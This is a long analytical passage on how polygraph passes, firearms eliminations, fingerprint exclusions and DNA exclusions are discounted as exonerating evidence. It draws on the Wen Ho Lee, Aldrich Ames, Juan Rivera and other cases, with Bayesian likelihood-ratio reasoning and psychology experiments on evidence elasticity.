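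Lee took an FBI polygraph on January 24, 1984. His first answers seem to have worried the examiner, who questioned him further and then judged him truthful. The FBI closed the case in March. An internal memo justified this by noting that Lee had given an interview, explained his actions and passed a polygraph.

### From pass to fail in seven weeks

By 1998 Lee was the FBI's prime suspect in the apparent leak to China of design information about the W-88 nuclear warhead. According to Attkisson's CBS News report *Wen Ho Lee's Problematic Polygraph*, Ed Curran, the Energy Department's head of counterintelligence, was reluctant to leave Lee in his job and ordered a polygraph.

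An examiner from Wackenhut, a security contractor, tested Lee on December 23. Before the test, Lee disclosed that two Chinese weapons scientists had visited his Beijing hotel room in 1988. He said one of them asked about the W-88 and he replied that he did not know the answer. The examiner then asked whether Lee had ever committed espionage, given classified weapons data to an unauthorised person, had contact with anyone in order to commit espionage, or had personal contact with anyone he knew to be a spy. Lee answered no each time, and the examiner found no deception.

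FBI agents were waiting in another room to interview Lee if he failed the polygraph. When they asked Curran what would happen if Lee passed, Curran said "it's not going to happen", according to *The FBI's Investigation of Wen Ho Lee and Sylvia Lee* (Attorney General's Review Team, 2000), part of a Justice Department review. The next day, the Energy Department suspended Lee's access to classified information, and Curran gave the FBI 30 days to resolve the matter.

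On January 22, 1999, the FBI's Albuquerque office told headquarters that Lee did not appear to be the person who had leaked the W-88 information. It collected the polygraph charts the same day, a month after the test, and sent them to the FBI's polygraph unit.

Energy Department staff were also rereading the charts. In a late January email to Curran, quoted by the review team, the writer expressed no doubt about Lee's answers on espionage and weapons data but was "really uncomfortable" about Lee's contacts and recommended a new test on that issue alone. In a later report, the department stated that the pass "could not be duplicated or substantiated" and gave no opinion on any of the four answers. The National Research Council dates this rereading to January, but the review team places the report between February 2 and 10. If the review team is right, the department abandoned the whole pass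 only after the FBI's polygraph unit became involved.

That unit concluded on February 2 that Lee "did not pass", although it cautioned that it could not officially evaluate a test the FBI had not run. That day, the Energy Department was preparing to give Lee his old job back. Curran asked an FBI official whether there was anything he should know first. The official said no but called back two hours later to say that Lee had failed, and the department halted his reinstatement.

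The FBI gave Lee its own test on February 10. The examiner scored two of his answers as deceptive and two as inconclusive. The test apparently compared his reactions to the relevant questions and to neutral ones, such as "Are you married?" An honest suspect can fail such a test from fear of the accusation alone, because the neutral questions give him little reason to worry.

Lee agreed to a search of his office on March 5, and investigators found that he had copied classified weapons files to an unsecured computer and then to portable tapes. Two days later, an FBI agent told him at least 30 times that he had failed his polygraphs, by Attkisson's count. The laboratory fired him on March 8.

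A grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, none of which accused him of giving secrets to another country. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the rest. The judge sentenced him to the nine months he had already spent in jail and apologised for the conditions in which the government had held him.

Lee's guilty plea does not show that his passing polygraph result in December was wrong. The examiner had asked about espionage and giving data to other people, not about copying files, so Lee could have answered all four questions truthfully and still have committed the crime he admitted.

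### The scoring sheets

CBS News obtained parts of the scoring sheets from the December test. Three polygraphers (the examiner, a supervisor and a quality control reviewer) had scored the charts, giving each relevant question a separate total. A total above +3 counts as truthful, below −3 as deceptive, and anything in between as inconclusive. CBS News' *Lee Polygraph Scores* reports that all three reached almost identical results and found no significant response to any of the four questions.

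Richard Keifer, a former head of the FBI's polygraph programme, told Attkisson that the scores were "crystal clear" and that he had never scored anyone so high for truthfulness. He thought two examiners should never reach opposite conclusions from the same chart, so somebody must have made a mistake.

The 1981 experiment with six interpreters showed that examiners disagree more often than Keifer's remark suggests. But a strict reader is most likely to overturn a narrow pass. To turn a clear pass on one question into a fail, a reader would have to lower that question's total by more than six points.

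The published scores leave room for doubt. All three scorers worked at the same test centre, so the second and third may have known what the first had concluded. Their agreement shows only that they read the charts alike. A spy who controlled his reactions would have produced charts that every scorer read as truthful. The FBI declined to explain its own reading to CBS News. The National Research Council concluded that nobody could interpret the conflicting accounts without the polygraph charts.

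### Did the pass mislead the FBI?

Specter took the opposite view, that the government had trusted Lee's passes too much, beginning in 1984. Lee had lied about the phone call, and some of the papers he sent to Taiwan were stamped as not for foreign distribution. Specter thought these facts called for a longer investigation whatever the polygraph had shown. Because the FBI closed the case, Lee kept his access to secret files and was able to copy them in 1993 and 1994.

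Specter argued that the reported pass in December 1998 threw the FBI "off course". In his view, the pass was a mistake that reviewers had exposed by late January and the FBI's February test had confirmed. Meanwhile, Lee had begun deleting large numbers of files. He deleted more on the day he failed the FBI's test and over the following week, yet the FBI took another three weeks to ask for permission to search his computer. Specter also blamed failures unrelated to the polygraph, including the Justice Department's refusal in 1997 to forward an FBI request for a surveillance warrant.

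The Albuquerque office's memo supports part of this argument. In it, the office concluded from Lee's polygraph pass and his signed statement of innocence that the FBI had no reason to think he was deceiving the bureau. The review team called this judgment premature because agents had not yet searched Lee's computer files or interviewed his wife, who was also under investigation.

Even an accurate pass would not have justified skipping that work. However, Specter's strongest evidence is about Lee's conduct. The deletions suggest that Lee wanted to hide his copying, which he later admitted, but they do not show that he had given the files to China. Lee's failed test in February does not prove that the December charts showed deception, because the two tests used different questions and apparently different formats. By February, Lee had also lost his access and had reason to believe that his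 career was in danger.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames is a clearer example of officials trusting passed polygraphs too much. Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. He later said his Soviet handlers had advised him to sleep well, stay calm and be friendly to the examiner. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000, and a colleague reported his spending. He kept working at the CIA until the FBI arrested him in 1994.

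Suppose Ames's spending had made it 10 percent probable that he was a spy. Passing the more sensitive polygraph in the National Research Council's example would have lowered that to about 2.6 percent. That is still 26 times the example's base rate of 1 in 1,000, and more than enough reason to examine his bank records. The CIA could have fully counted the pass in his favor and still continued the investigation.

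Ames's passes don't show how often the polygraph misses spies. A test that catches 80 percent of spies still passes one in five, and those who pass have more time to do the kind of damage that makes them well known. To measure the false negative rate, researchers would need to know how many spies took the test, including those who were never caught.

### What the accuracy research supports

The National Research Council's 2003 review drew on 57 studies. It measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The median was 0.86 in laboratory experiments and 0.89 in a much smaller group of field studies. The review concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can separate liars from truthful people at rates well above chance but far below perfection,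 if the people tested have no training in countermeasures.

Those figures probably overstate accuracy in security agencies. Most of the research was low quality, and very little of it concerned screening, in which the examiner asks broad questions rather than questions about a known incident. Field studies also tend to undercount guilty people who pass, as Orne had warned. The committee judged the polygraph too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

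The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar revisited the committee's work in 2019 and found that its main conclusions still stood and that the research had improved little. Charles Honts and two colleagues judged the comparison-question test more favourably in a 2021 analysis of 138 datasets. Both reviews mainly concern tests about specific incidents, so neither establishes how much a pass should count in security screening.

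In Lee's December test, the examiner asked broad questions about espionage, although the FBI was investigating a particular leak. The accuracy figures therefore apply only loosely to his pass, as they would to a fail on the same questions.

### The Pentagon's leak tests in 2026

The US Defense Department has recently used polygraphs to look for people who speak to journalists. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's chief of staff ordered a leak investigation that could include polygraphs, CBS News reported. In August 2026, investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers. They asked officers and civilian employees about leaks, including some about the Iran war, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026). The whole staff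 numbers between 1,500 and 2,000, according to *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

In late October, Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's director for strategy, plans and policy. *Hegseth Goons Scramble to Trash Fired Top General* (Neal, 2026) quotes an anonymous Pentagon official who said Sylvia had failed three polygraphs about leaking classified information. *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026) cites another official, who put the number at four and said Sylvia had acknowledged misconduct afterwards.

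According to accounts of an internal Air Force report, Sylvia admitted giving classified information to two reporters over a year, but news outlets carried anonymous denials on his behalf. The Pentagon referred the matter to the Justice Department, but nobody had announced criminal charges when Neal's article appeared on October 29. In *Leak Outs Fired General As Alleged Leaker*, Gosztola (2026) recounts a former military lawyer's argument that disclosing the results broke the Privacy Act.

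If the reported admissions are accurate, they are much stronger evidence than the polygraphs. The number of failed tests means little unless we know how many Sylvia took. At the sensitive setting from the earlier example, failing three out of three independent tests would multiply the odds of guilt by 125. Failing at least three out of ten would multiply them by only about 5, because an honest person would fail that many about a fifth of the time. Repeated tests of one person are not fully independent, so the real figures would probably be lower.

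The public reporting does not establish whether passing a polygraph cleared anyone. It does not show how many Joint Staff members passed, whether they kept their access, or whether they faced further tests. It also does not show whether Sylvia's tests were among those in August or whether he passed any. Raw Story's *Questions fly as Hegseth team changes major 'misconduct' story on fired general* (2026) quotes Barbara Starr, a former CNN reporter, who asked whether the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had known of the three failed tests and still kept Sylvia in his job.

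At the sensitive setting, about 8 of 50 honest employees would fail a single test. Without the full results, the public cannot tell whether the Pentagon found a leaker with an informative test or tested many people and publicised one person's failure.

### Which reasons justify discounting Lee's pass?

The best justification for what the Energy Department did on December 24 is that leaving a spy in place would have done more harm than suspending an innocent man. If officials had thought there was a 30 percent chance that Lee was a spy, a pass at the sensitive setting would have lowered it to about 9 percent, which is still far too high for someone with access to warhead designs. But if no result could have changed the decision to suspend him, the department should not have presented the test as a way to clear him.

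Countermeasures are a reasonable worry in an espionage case, since a foreign service may train its agents to use them. The published accounts describe no sign that Lee used any, and the same worry would make a failed test less informative too.

The error rates also give no particular reason to discount Lee's pass. The cut-offs for passing and failing were symmetrical, although this does not guarantee equal error rates, and his reported scores were far from the borderline. If the score sheets are accurate, his pass deserved more weight than an average one.

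Selective reporting by Lee cannot explain why the government discounted the polygraph he passed, because the government arranged the test and saw the result. The government, however, tested him again after he passed, and an agent then cited failed "polygraphs," in the plural, to pressure him.

### Rescoring only the passes

Checking a pass is sensible quality control, and the Energy Department routinely reviewed its polygraph reports. It becomes a problem when an agency acts on a failed test at once but treats a pass as provisional until a second reader approves it. The FBI planned to question Lee immediately, without a second reading, if he failed the December test. He passed, and six weeks later a unit that had not run the test gave the decisive reading.

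Rescoring only the passes changes the error rates. Suppose the first reader flags 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of honest employees, and a second reader then overturns 40 percent of the spies' passes and 20 percent of the honest employees' passes. The agency now flags 88 percent of spies and about 33 percent of honest employees. A fail multiplies the odds of guilt by about 2.7 instead of 5, while a pass that survives both readings divides them by 5.6 instead of 4.2. The agency should therefore trust its fails less and its surviving passes more.

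An overturned pass can still be evidence of innocence. In this example, 8 percent of all spies and 16.8 percent of all honest employees pass at first and then have the result overturned, so an overturned pass roughly halves the odds of guilt. It would be evidence of guilt only if the second reader were more than 4.2 times as likely to overturn a spy's pass as an honest employee's.

An agency can avoid this distortion by sending both passes and fails to a second reader who does not know the first result. Lee's February fail should have had the same scrutiny as his December pass, but the details of the February test were still largely classified when the National Research Council examined the case in 2003.

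## Forensic comparisons that exclude a suspect: firearms and DNA

Officials knew that Wen Ho Lee had passed a polygraph test, but they discounted the result. A forensic laboratory can weaken an exculpatory result before officials see it, when it writes its report. A finding that a trace did not come from the suspect or the suspect's weapon is called an elimination or exclusion. Many American laboratories restrict when firearms examiners may report an elimination, so an examiner who finds that bullets from a crime scene don't match a suspect's gun may have to report the comparison as "inconclusive". DNA analysts routinely exclude people, and disputes about their exclusions are mostly over what an exclusion proves.

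### How examiners compare bullets and cartridge cases

When a gun fires, the spiral grooves inside its barrel scratch the bullet. The firing pin and other parts leave marks on the cartridge case, the metal casing that held the bullet and powder. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint No. 2127* (2024) describes how examiners use these marks. They first compare class characteristics, design features that many guns share, such as the calibre and the direction of the grooves. If these differ, the examiner eliminates the gun.

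If the class characteristics agree, the examiner uses a comparison microscope to view the crime-scene item alongside a test shot from the suspect's gun. The examiner looks for individual characteristics, the tiny marks that come from random imperfections, wear and damage. The commission that oversees crime laboratories in Texas prefers to call these marks "accidental", because different guns may share some of them.

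Most accredited American laboratories report the outcome on a scale from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE). An identification means that the individual marks agree more closely than marks from two different guns would. An elimination means that the class or individual characteristics disagree significantly. Anything else is inconclusive, and AFTE distinguishes three types. In type A, some individual marks agree, but too few for an identification. In type B, the marks are too sparse or unclear to show agreement or disagreement. In type C, the individual marks disagree, but not enough for an elimination. AFTE sets no numerical minimum for "enough", so examiners rely on their training and experience.

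### Laboratories that restrict eliminations

AFTE's scale allows an examiner to eliminate a gun based on its individual marks alone, but its guidance discourages this. Its *Summary of the Examination Method* reserves such eliminations for "exceptional situations". *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2024) quotes another AFTE guideline, which requires the examiner to document the gun's history and notes that "the protocols of many laboratories do not allow" such eliminations.

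The FBI's laboratory is the best-documented example of a laboratory that restricts eliminations. When eight of its examiners took part in a study published in 2003, its policy let them eliminate a gun only if the class characteristics differed. A 2009 primer from the same laboratory, *Is a Match Really a Match?*, describes eliminations the same way. In a 2018 study of 56 examiners and trainees, mostly from the United States and Canada, 13 percent of the examiners said they were not permitted to eliminate a gun based on individual marks. The Texas Forensic Science Commission found that some laboratories forbid these eliminations, some allow them, and others allow them only if the examiner has the gun.

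Under a ban on excluding guns of the same model based on differences in their marks, an examiner must write "inconclusive" even when two such pistols leave plainly different marks. No equivalent restriction applies to identifications, so an examiner who sees enough agreement can identify the gun without documenting its history.

### What an inconclusive result is worth

If inconclusive results came only from poor-quality marks, they should be about equally common whether or not the suspect's gun fired the shot. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, tested this by reanalysing studies in which the researchers knew which gun had fired each item. In the largest suitable American study, from Ames Laboratory in 2014, 218 examiners compared cartridge cases from new pistols of a single model.

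The examiners called 11 of 1,090 same-gun pairs inconclusive, or 1.0 percent. They did the same with 737 of 2,180 different-gun pairs, or 33.8 percent. The likelihood ratio of an inconclusive result is therefore

(11 / 1,090) / (737 / 2,180) ≈ 0.03

which means that an inconclusive result divided the odds that the two cases came from the same gun by 33.5. If other evidence had made it 50 percent probable that a suspect's gun was the right one, an inconclusive result of this kind would have lowered that to about 3 percent. A juror who took the word at face value would have stayed at 50.

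The pattern holds in other American and Canadian studies, although its size varies. In the counts Hofmann and colleagues compiled, an inconclusive result divided the odds of a same-gun pair by 76 in a 2018 study and by 4.7 in a 2020 study that used three-dimensional scans. They estimate that the eight FBI examiners, who worked under the restrictive policy, called 79 percent of different-gun pairs inconclusive. Those examiners identified every same-gun pair, so all their inconclusive results came from different guns.

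Laboratory bans explain only part of this. The Ames researchers told examiners not to follow their own laboratories' review procedures, although some examiners still thought they could not eliminate a gun of the same model. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that examiners are more willing to make an identification than an elimination when the evidence is equally strong. In studies of mostly European examiners, inconclusive results were spread more evenly between same-gun and different-gun pairs, which Hofmann and colleagues take as a sign that the imbalance can be fixed. Those studies also had more outright errors, perhaps because some used harder comparisons.

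*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest view of what examiners see when they call a result inconclusive. In the study, 228 American examiners made 1,811 comparisons with guns that had been in ordinary circulation, and the researchers recorded the types of inconclusive result. The last column below is calculated from their counts and leaves out ten inconclusive results that the examiners did not assign to a type.

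| Decision | Same gun (911 pairs) | Different guns (900 pairs) | Effect on the odds that the gun is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 851 | 5 | multiplies by 168 |
| Inconclusive, some agreement (A) | 38 | 27 | multiplies by 1.4 |
| Inconclusive, unclear marks (B) | 19 | 86 | divides by 4.6 |
| Inconclusive, disagreement (C) | 1 | 201 | divides by about 200 |
| Elimination | 1 | 572 | divides by about 580 |

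A type C result was about as strong evidence against the suspect's gun being the source as an identification was for it. The exact figure depends on a single same-gun pair, but even with five such pairs, a type C result would have divided the odds that the gun was the source by about 40. A type A result pointed slightly towards the suspect's gun. If a laboratory reports all three types with the same word, readers therefore can't distinguish strong exculpatory evidence from results that mean little.

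Guyll and colleagues conclude that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence. The psychologists Andrew Smith and Gary Wells fitted a mathematical model to the same data. Cramer (2023) reports in *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method* that they think the examiners "almost certainly knew" that most of their inconclusive pairs were mismatches. Smith and Wells suggest that some examiners may not want to hurt the police and prosecutors who employ them. The data can't show motives, however, and examiners have another reason not to report a mismatch.

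### Worn barrels and damaged bullets

Examiners' main defence is that a gun can change after the crime. Firing, cleaning and rust alter its surfaces, and an owner who wants to avoid detection can file or replace the barrel. A bullet fired before the change may not match a test shot fired after it, even though both came from the same gun. SWGGUN's *Elimination Factors Related to FA/TM Examinations*, a guideline from a working group of firearms examiners, therefore lists the tool's history and the time between the crime and the analysis as factors to consider.

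Wear can change the marks a gun leaves, which is a good reason to trust a mismatch less than a match. If the marks agree, wear has evidently not erased them, whereas a mismatch could mean a different gun or the same gun in a different condition. Most error-rate studies barely test the effect of wear, because researchers typically collect all the shots from a gun within a short time.

But this argument justifies discounting type C disagreements, not banning their use. Suppose wear or tampering made 5 percent of same-gun pairs look like type C disagreements. Since examiners gave that result to 22 percent of different-gun pairs, it would still divide the odds that the marks came from the same gun by about 4.5. If police seized the gun an hour after the shooting, the discount should be much smaller. An examiner could report the disagreement and explain how wear might have caused it, so that the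 defence and the jury could consider when the police found the gun. Smith and Wells similarly propose that examiners first say whether the marks match, and address alteration and damage separately.

Bullets from real crimes are also often bent or broken, which makes them hard to compare whichever gun fired them. If 30 percent of items were too damaged to compare and examiners judged the rest as they did in the Ames study, they would call about 31 percent of same-gun pairs and 54 percent of different-gun pairs inconclusive. An inconclusive result would then divide the odds that the suspect's gun fired the bullet by only 1.7, instead of 33.5. A defence lawyer therefore cannot apply the study's figure to an inconclusive report without knowing whether the examiner saw poor marks or clear marks that disagreed.

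### Can eliminations be wrong?

Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that researchers have neglected false eliminations. She reviewed 28 firearms studies and found that only 45 percent reported both false positive and false negative rates. In the Ames study, examiners wrongly eliminated 0.4 percent of same-gun pairs and wrongly identified 1.0 percent of different-gun pairs. In a later study with deliberately difficult comparisons, false eliminations were more common than false identifications, at 1.8 percent and 0.9 percent. Neither study justifies a laboratory policy of allowing identifications freely while forbidding eliminations.

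Examiners can also make mistakes when they base eliminations on class characteristics, which restrictive laboratories do allow. In one test that Cuellar describes, 29 of 67 examiners failed to exclude an item that researchers had designed as a class mismatch. Cuellar also cites a study by Hicklin, Parks and colleagues as evidence that examiners struggle with class differences. In that study, 49 examiners made 3,156 bullet comparisons, some of them with damaged bullets.

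A false elimination can also help convict someone. In 1995 a Houston police examiner testified that there was "no way in the world" a .22 calibre pistol belonging to a man named Guevara could have fired a bullet from a murder victim's body. The police had not submitted Guevara's pistol for comparison, and the examiner had judged the bullet's calibre without a microscope. The examiner's testimony implicated Nanon Williams, who had carried a .25 calibre gun, and a jury convicted him of capital murder. Later testing showed that the bullet came from Guevara's pistol. The Texas Forensic Science Commission, which reviewed the error, takes no position on whether Williams is guilty.

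The examiner misjudged the calibre, which is a class characteristic, so a ban on eliminating guns based on individual marks would not have prevented the mistake. The case is a reason to test and check eliminations as carefully as identifications, particularly when only a few guns are in question and ruling one out incriminates the owner of another.

### Blind tests and court rulings

Researchers disagree about whether to count an inconclusive result as an error. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) summarises the debate. In the Ames study, the false positive rate was 1.0 percent of all different-gun pairs, or 1.5 percent when inconclusive results were excluded. If every failure to eliminate a different gun counts as an error, the error rate is about 35 percent. Using a likelihood ratio avoids the dispute, because "inconclusive" is then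 a third result with its own evidential strength.

The way laboratories grade their staff can encourage inconclusive results. The Fort Worth police laboratory used to mark every inconclusive answer in its proficiency tests as correct. The Texas Forensic Science Commission pointed out that this gave examiners an incentive to answer "inconclusive" rather than risk an error.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has tried to test examiners without their knowledge by slipping mock evidence into ordinary casework. The first published results contained no false identifications or eliminations, but about 40 percent of the answers were inconclusive. In 2025 the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including the centre's head, Peter Stout, looked at cases in which examiners had spotted the mock evidence. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), examiners who knew they were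 being tested were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive".

If that finding holds, the inconclusive rates in ordinary studies are too high, and the likelihood ratios calculated from them may not fit casework. But the evidence is thin, since only 11 examiners took part in each kind of test and three of them recognised the mock samples. The journal that published the analysis has opened an investigation after complaints, and Stout himself doubts that the results apply to the roughly 900 examiners in the country. Undark also reports that Cuellar and her colleagues consider all 28 studies they examined invalid because of serious flaws.

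Courts have responded mainly by limiting identifications. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled that an examiner should not have given an "unqualified opinion" that crime-scene bullets came from the defendant's gun. AFTE objected that the court had not defined the term. The court accepted that an examiner could call the marks consistent or inconsistent with a particular gun. That wording treats both sides alike and would let an examiner describe a type C mismatch as a mismatch.

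In *State v. Adams* (2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals held that prosecutors had not shown the AFTE method to be scientifically valid. As of March 2026, other American judges still followed precedent and admitted testimony based on the method. Excluding an identification protects a defendant from an overstated match, but it doesn't help a defendant when the examiner saw that the marks disagreed and the laboratory reported the result as "inconclusive."

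### Fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners exclude people much more freely, and more of their exclusions are wrong. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery and colleagues tested 169 examiners with prints from known fingers. On prints clear enough to identify someone, the examiners wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of same-finger pairs and wrongly identified 0.1 percent of different-finger pairs. A similar 2025 study, which used prints from database searches, also found that false exclusions were far more common than false identifications.

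These error rates justify giving a fingerprint exclusion less weight than an identification. In the 2011 study, examiners excluded 3,622 of 4,083 pairs of prints from different fingers and 450 of 5,969 pairs from the same finger, so an exclusion divided the odds that the two prints came from the same finger by about 12. An identification multiplied those odds by about 400. But an exclusion is nearly three times as strong as a pass on the sensitive polygraph in the spy example.

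An inconclusive fingerprint result pointed in the opposite direction from an inconclusive firearms result. Examiners gave it to 31 percent of same-finger pairs and 11 percent of different-finger pairs, so it raised the odds that the prints came from the same finger by a factor of about 2.8. An inconclusive result has no fixed evidential value, and a court can learn its value only from how examiners in that field use the term.

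### When a DNA exclusion is strong evidence

A DNA profile records which genetic variants a person has at about 20 places in the genome. If a stain contains clear DNA from one person and its profile differs from the suspect's at several of these places, the suspect is not the source, unless somebody mixed up or contaminated the samples. Unlike a firearms examiner, the analyst does not have to account for wear, because a person's inherited DNA variants do not change between the crime and the test.

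A DNA test can exclude a suspect as the source of a sample without showing that the suspect is innocent. Because a test almost always excludes an innocent suspect, the likelihood ratio for guilt after an exclusion is roughly the probability that the DNA would be someone else's even if the suspect were guilty. For a cigarette end on a busy street, that probability might be 95 percent, and an exclusion would barely change the odds of guilt. For semen from a victim raped by a lone stranger, it might be 5 percent, and an exclusion would divide the odds of guilt by 20.

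A DNA match is usually much stronger evidence than an exclusion, because an innocent stranger has only a tiny chance of matching a full profile by coincidence. A prosecutor can therefore give a match more weight without being inconsistent. The mistake is to assume, without evidence, that the DNA is unrelated to the crime once tests show it isn't the suspect's.

Some laboratories have kept exclusions from the defence. Before John Willis was tried for rape in Chicago, the police laboratory's tests excluded him as the source of the semen. Nobody gave the results to his lawyer, and the analyst testified that the tests were inconclusive. DNA testing cleared Willis in 1999. In North Carolina, Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers, warned in 2011 that the state crime laboratory had wrongly reported DNA results as inconclusive and that nobody knew how often this had happened.

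### Juan Rivera

In August 1992, someone raped and murdered Holly Staker, an 11-year-old who was babysitting in Waukegan, Illinois. Police questioned Juan Rivera, 19, over four days until he signed a confession. Records from his electronic ankle monitor indicated that he was at home on the evening of the murder. A jury convicted him in 1993, and after an appeals court ordered a new trial, a second jury convicted him in 1998.

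In 2005 DNA testing showed that semen from the girl's body was not Rivera's, and a judge ordered a third trial. Prosecutors suggested that the girl had had sex with someone else before the murder and that Rivera had attacked her without leaving semen. They also said the sample might have been contaminated. In 2009 a third jury convicted him.

Both explanations were possible, so the exclusion alone did not prove Rivera innocent. But prosecutors needed one of them to be likely. Suppose that if Rivera was guilty, there was a 2 percent chance the semen would belong to someone else. The exclusion would then divide the odds of his guilt by 50. For his guilt to remain at least 95 percent probable, the other evidence would have had to make it about 99.9 percent probable before the exclusion was considered. A confession after days of questioning, from a man whose monitor placed him at home, falls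 far short of that probability.

The Illinois Appellate Court reversed the conviction in December 2011. It found the prosecution's explanations for the semen highly improbable and held that no rational jury could have found Rivera guilty beyond a reasonable doubt. He left prison in January 2012, after almost 20 years in custody. In 2014 his former lawyers announced that the DNA from the semen matched blood on a weapon from another murder, committed in 2000 while Rivera was in prison.

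The jury may have trusted Rivera's confession so much that it looked for a way to reconcile the DNA with his guilt. Psychologists have also studied this tendency in experiments. This jury was the third to convict Rivera and the first to know that the DNA excluded him, which suggests that the confession decided the case, rather than any doubt about the laboratory's work.

### How often prosecutors resist

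Rivera's prosecutors were not typical. For his book *Convicting the Innocent* (2011), the law professor Brandon Garrett studied the first 250 people exonerated by DNA testing in the United States. He found that most prosecutors agreed to overturn the conviction once a test had excluded the prisoner. A minority opposed overturning it, and some had earlier opposed the test.

Garrett's sample probably makes prosecutors look more cooperative than they are, because it contains only people who were exonerated. If a prosecutor successfully blocked a test, or persuaded a court that an exclusion did not matter, the prisoner would not be among the 250. The sample also leaves out prisoners whose tests confirmed their guilt, so it cannot show how often opposition to testing was reasonable.

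Prosecutors who oppose a DNA test often argue that an exclusion would prove nothing. That can be true of a cigarette end, but it is hard to defend when the prosecution itself attributed the evidence to the attacker at trial. Suppose a prosecutor is 95 percent sure that a prisoner is guilty and 90 percent sure that, if he is guilty, the semen is his. The prosecutor should expect a match, and an exclusion would lower the probability of guilt from 95 to about 66 percent.

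### Software that excludes a suspect

Many crime-scene samples contain DNA from several people, or so little DNA that some variants go undetected. Analysts used to call many of these samples inconclusive. Laboratories now use programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix, which model how the sample could have arisen and calculate a likelihood ratio for whether the suspect contributed to it. The result can be evidence that the suspect contributed or evidence that they did not.

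Johnny Lee Gates benefited from this. A Georgia jury had convicted him in 1977 of murdering Katharina Wright, whose killer had tied her up with a bathrobe belt and neckties. Decades later, TrueAllele analysed DNA from these items and excluded Gates. The killer must have handled the fabric to tie the knots, so the result was relevant, although people do not always leave detectable DNA on what they touch. In 2019 a judge ordered a new trial. The state appealed, and the Georgia Supreme Court upheld the order in 2020. Gates then accepted a plea deal without admitting guilt and went free after 43 years in custody.

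Prosecutors in northern New York charged Oral Hillary with murdering a 12-year-old boy. The DNA analysis program TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match between Hillary and DNA from under the boy's fingernail, so the prosecutors obtained an analysis from another program, STRmix, which favoured including him as a possible contributor. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done the necessary validation, and he later acquitted Hillary.

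A second analysis is reasonable when the first gives no clear answer, and two programs can give different results because they make different assumptions about faint DNA. But a prosecutor who runs a second program only after a disappointing result creates the same problem as an agency that retests an employee until he fails a polygraph. The court should therefore learn the results of every program that analysed the sample.

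## Experiments on how people discount exonerating evidence

Juan Rivera's third jury convicted him even though the jurors knew that DNA had excluded him. We can't infer from the verdict alone how much weight they gave the exclusion, or why. Psychologists can get closer to an answer by giving two groups the same evidence and changing only whether it points to guilt or innocence. In many of these experiments, people trust the evidence less when it points to innocence, although a careful reasoner would sometimes do the same.

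### Elastic evidence

*The 'elasticity' of criminal evidence* (Ask, Rebelius and Granhag, 2008) describes the best-known experiment, in which police trainees played investigators in a homicide case. Each trainee read a background file that cast suspicion on one person, and then received a witness statement, a photograph or a DNA result. This additional evidence supported the suspicion for some trainees and contradicted it for others, but was otherwise the same.

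Trainees rated the evidence as less reliable when it contradicted their suspicion, and they thought of more arguments against it. The difference was larger for witness statements than for photographs or DNA. Ask and his colleagues attribute this to elasticity, which is how much room a type of evidence leaves for interpretations people can justify to themselves. A witness may have had a poor view, misremembered or lied, but there are fewer such reasons to doubt a photograph.

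Rebelius (2011), in *Investigator bias*, reports 117 trainees. The experiment used three types of evidence, each pointing in one of two directions, so only about 20 trainees saw each version. It therefore gives at best a rough idea of how much more elastic one type of evidence is than another.

Karl Ask described another example to Åbo Akademi University. Police officers learned that a woman had locked a door at a crime scene. Officers who had heard about threatening phone calls thought she was keeping the killer out, while those who had heard a story about jealousy thought the locked door showed that she was the killer.

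Such reactions may stem from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In *Elasticity in evaluations of criminal evidence*, Ask, Reinhard and colleagues (2011) proposed that investigators relieve this discomfort by doubting a witness, but change their minds when the contrary evidence is DNA. They tested this in two experiments with law students, who first judged a homicide suspect's guilt and then received a witness statement or DNA result.

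The results supported only part of the theory. Contrary witness statements made the students uncomfortable, but contrary DNA evidence did not. Dissonance helped explain how much the students changed their judgments of guilt, but not why they rated contrary evidence as less reliable, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

### When doubting the source is reasonable

An investigator with good grounds for suspicion has some reason to doubt a witness who contradicts them. Suppose the investigator thinks a suspect is 80 percent likely to be guilty, and that a witness is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or merely guessing. The witness then says something that clears the suspect. There are two ways this could have happened:

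reliable witness, innocent suspect: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

guessing witness, who happens to clear the suspect: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The investigator should now think the witness is only 29 percent likely to be reliable (0.10 divided by 0.35). If the witness had incriminated the suspect, the figure would have risen to 62 percent. A rational investigator would therefore rate the witness very differently in the two cases, as the trainees did.

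The same reasoning predicts a smaller difference for DNA. If the investigator is initially 99 percent sure that the laboratory is reliable, that confidence falls to 97.5 percent after a contrary result and rises to 99.4 percent after a supporting one. So the 2008 ratings of individual pieces of evidence do not prove that the trainees were biased, even though the effect was stronger for witnesses.

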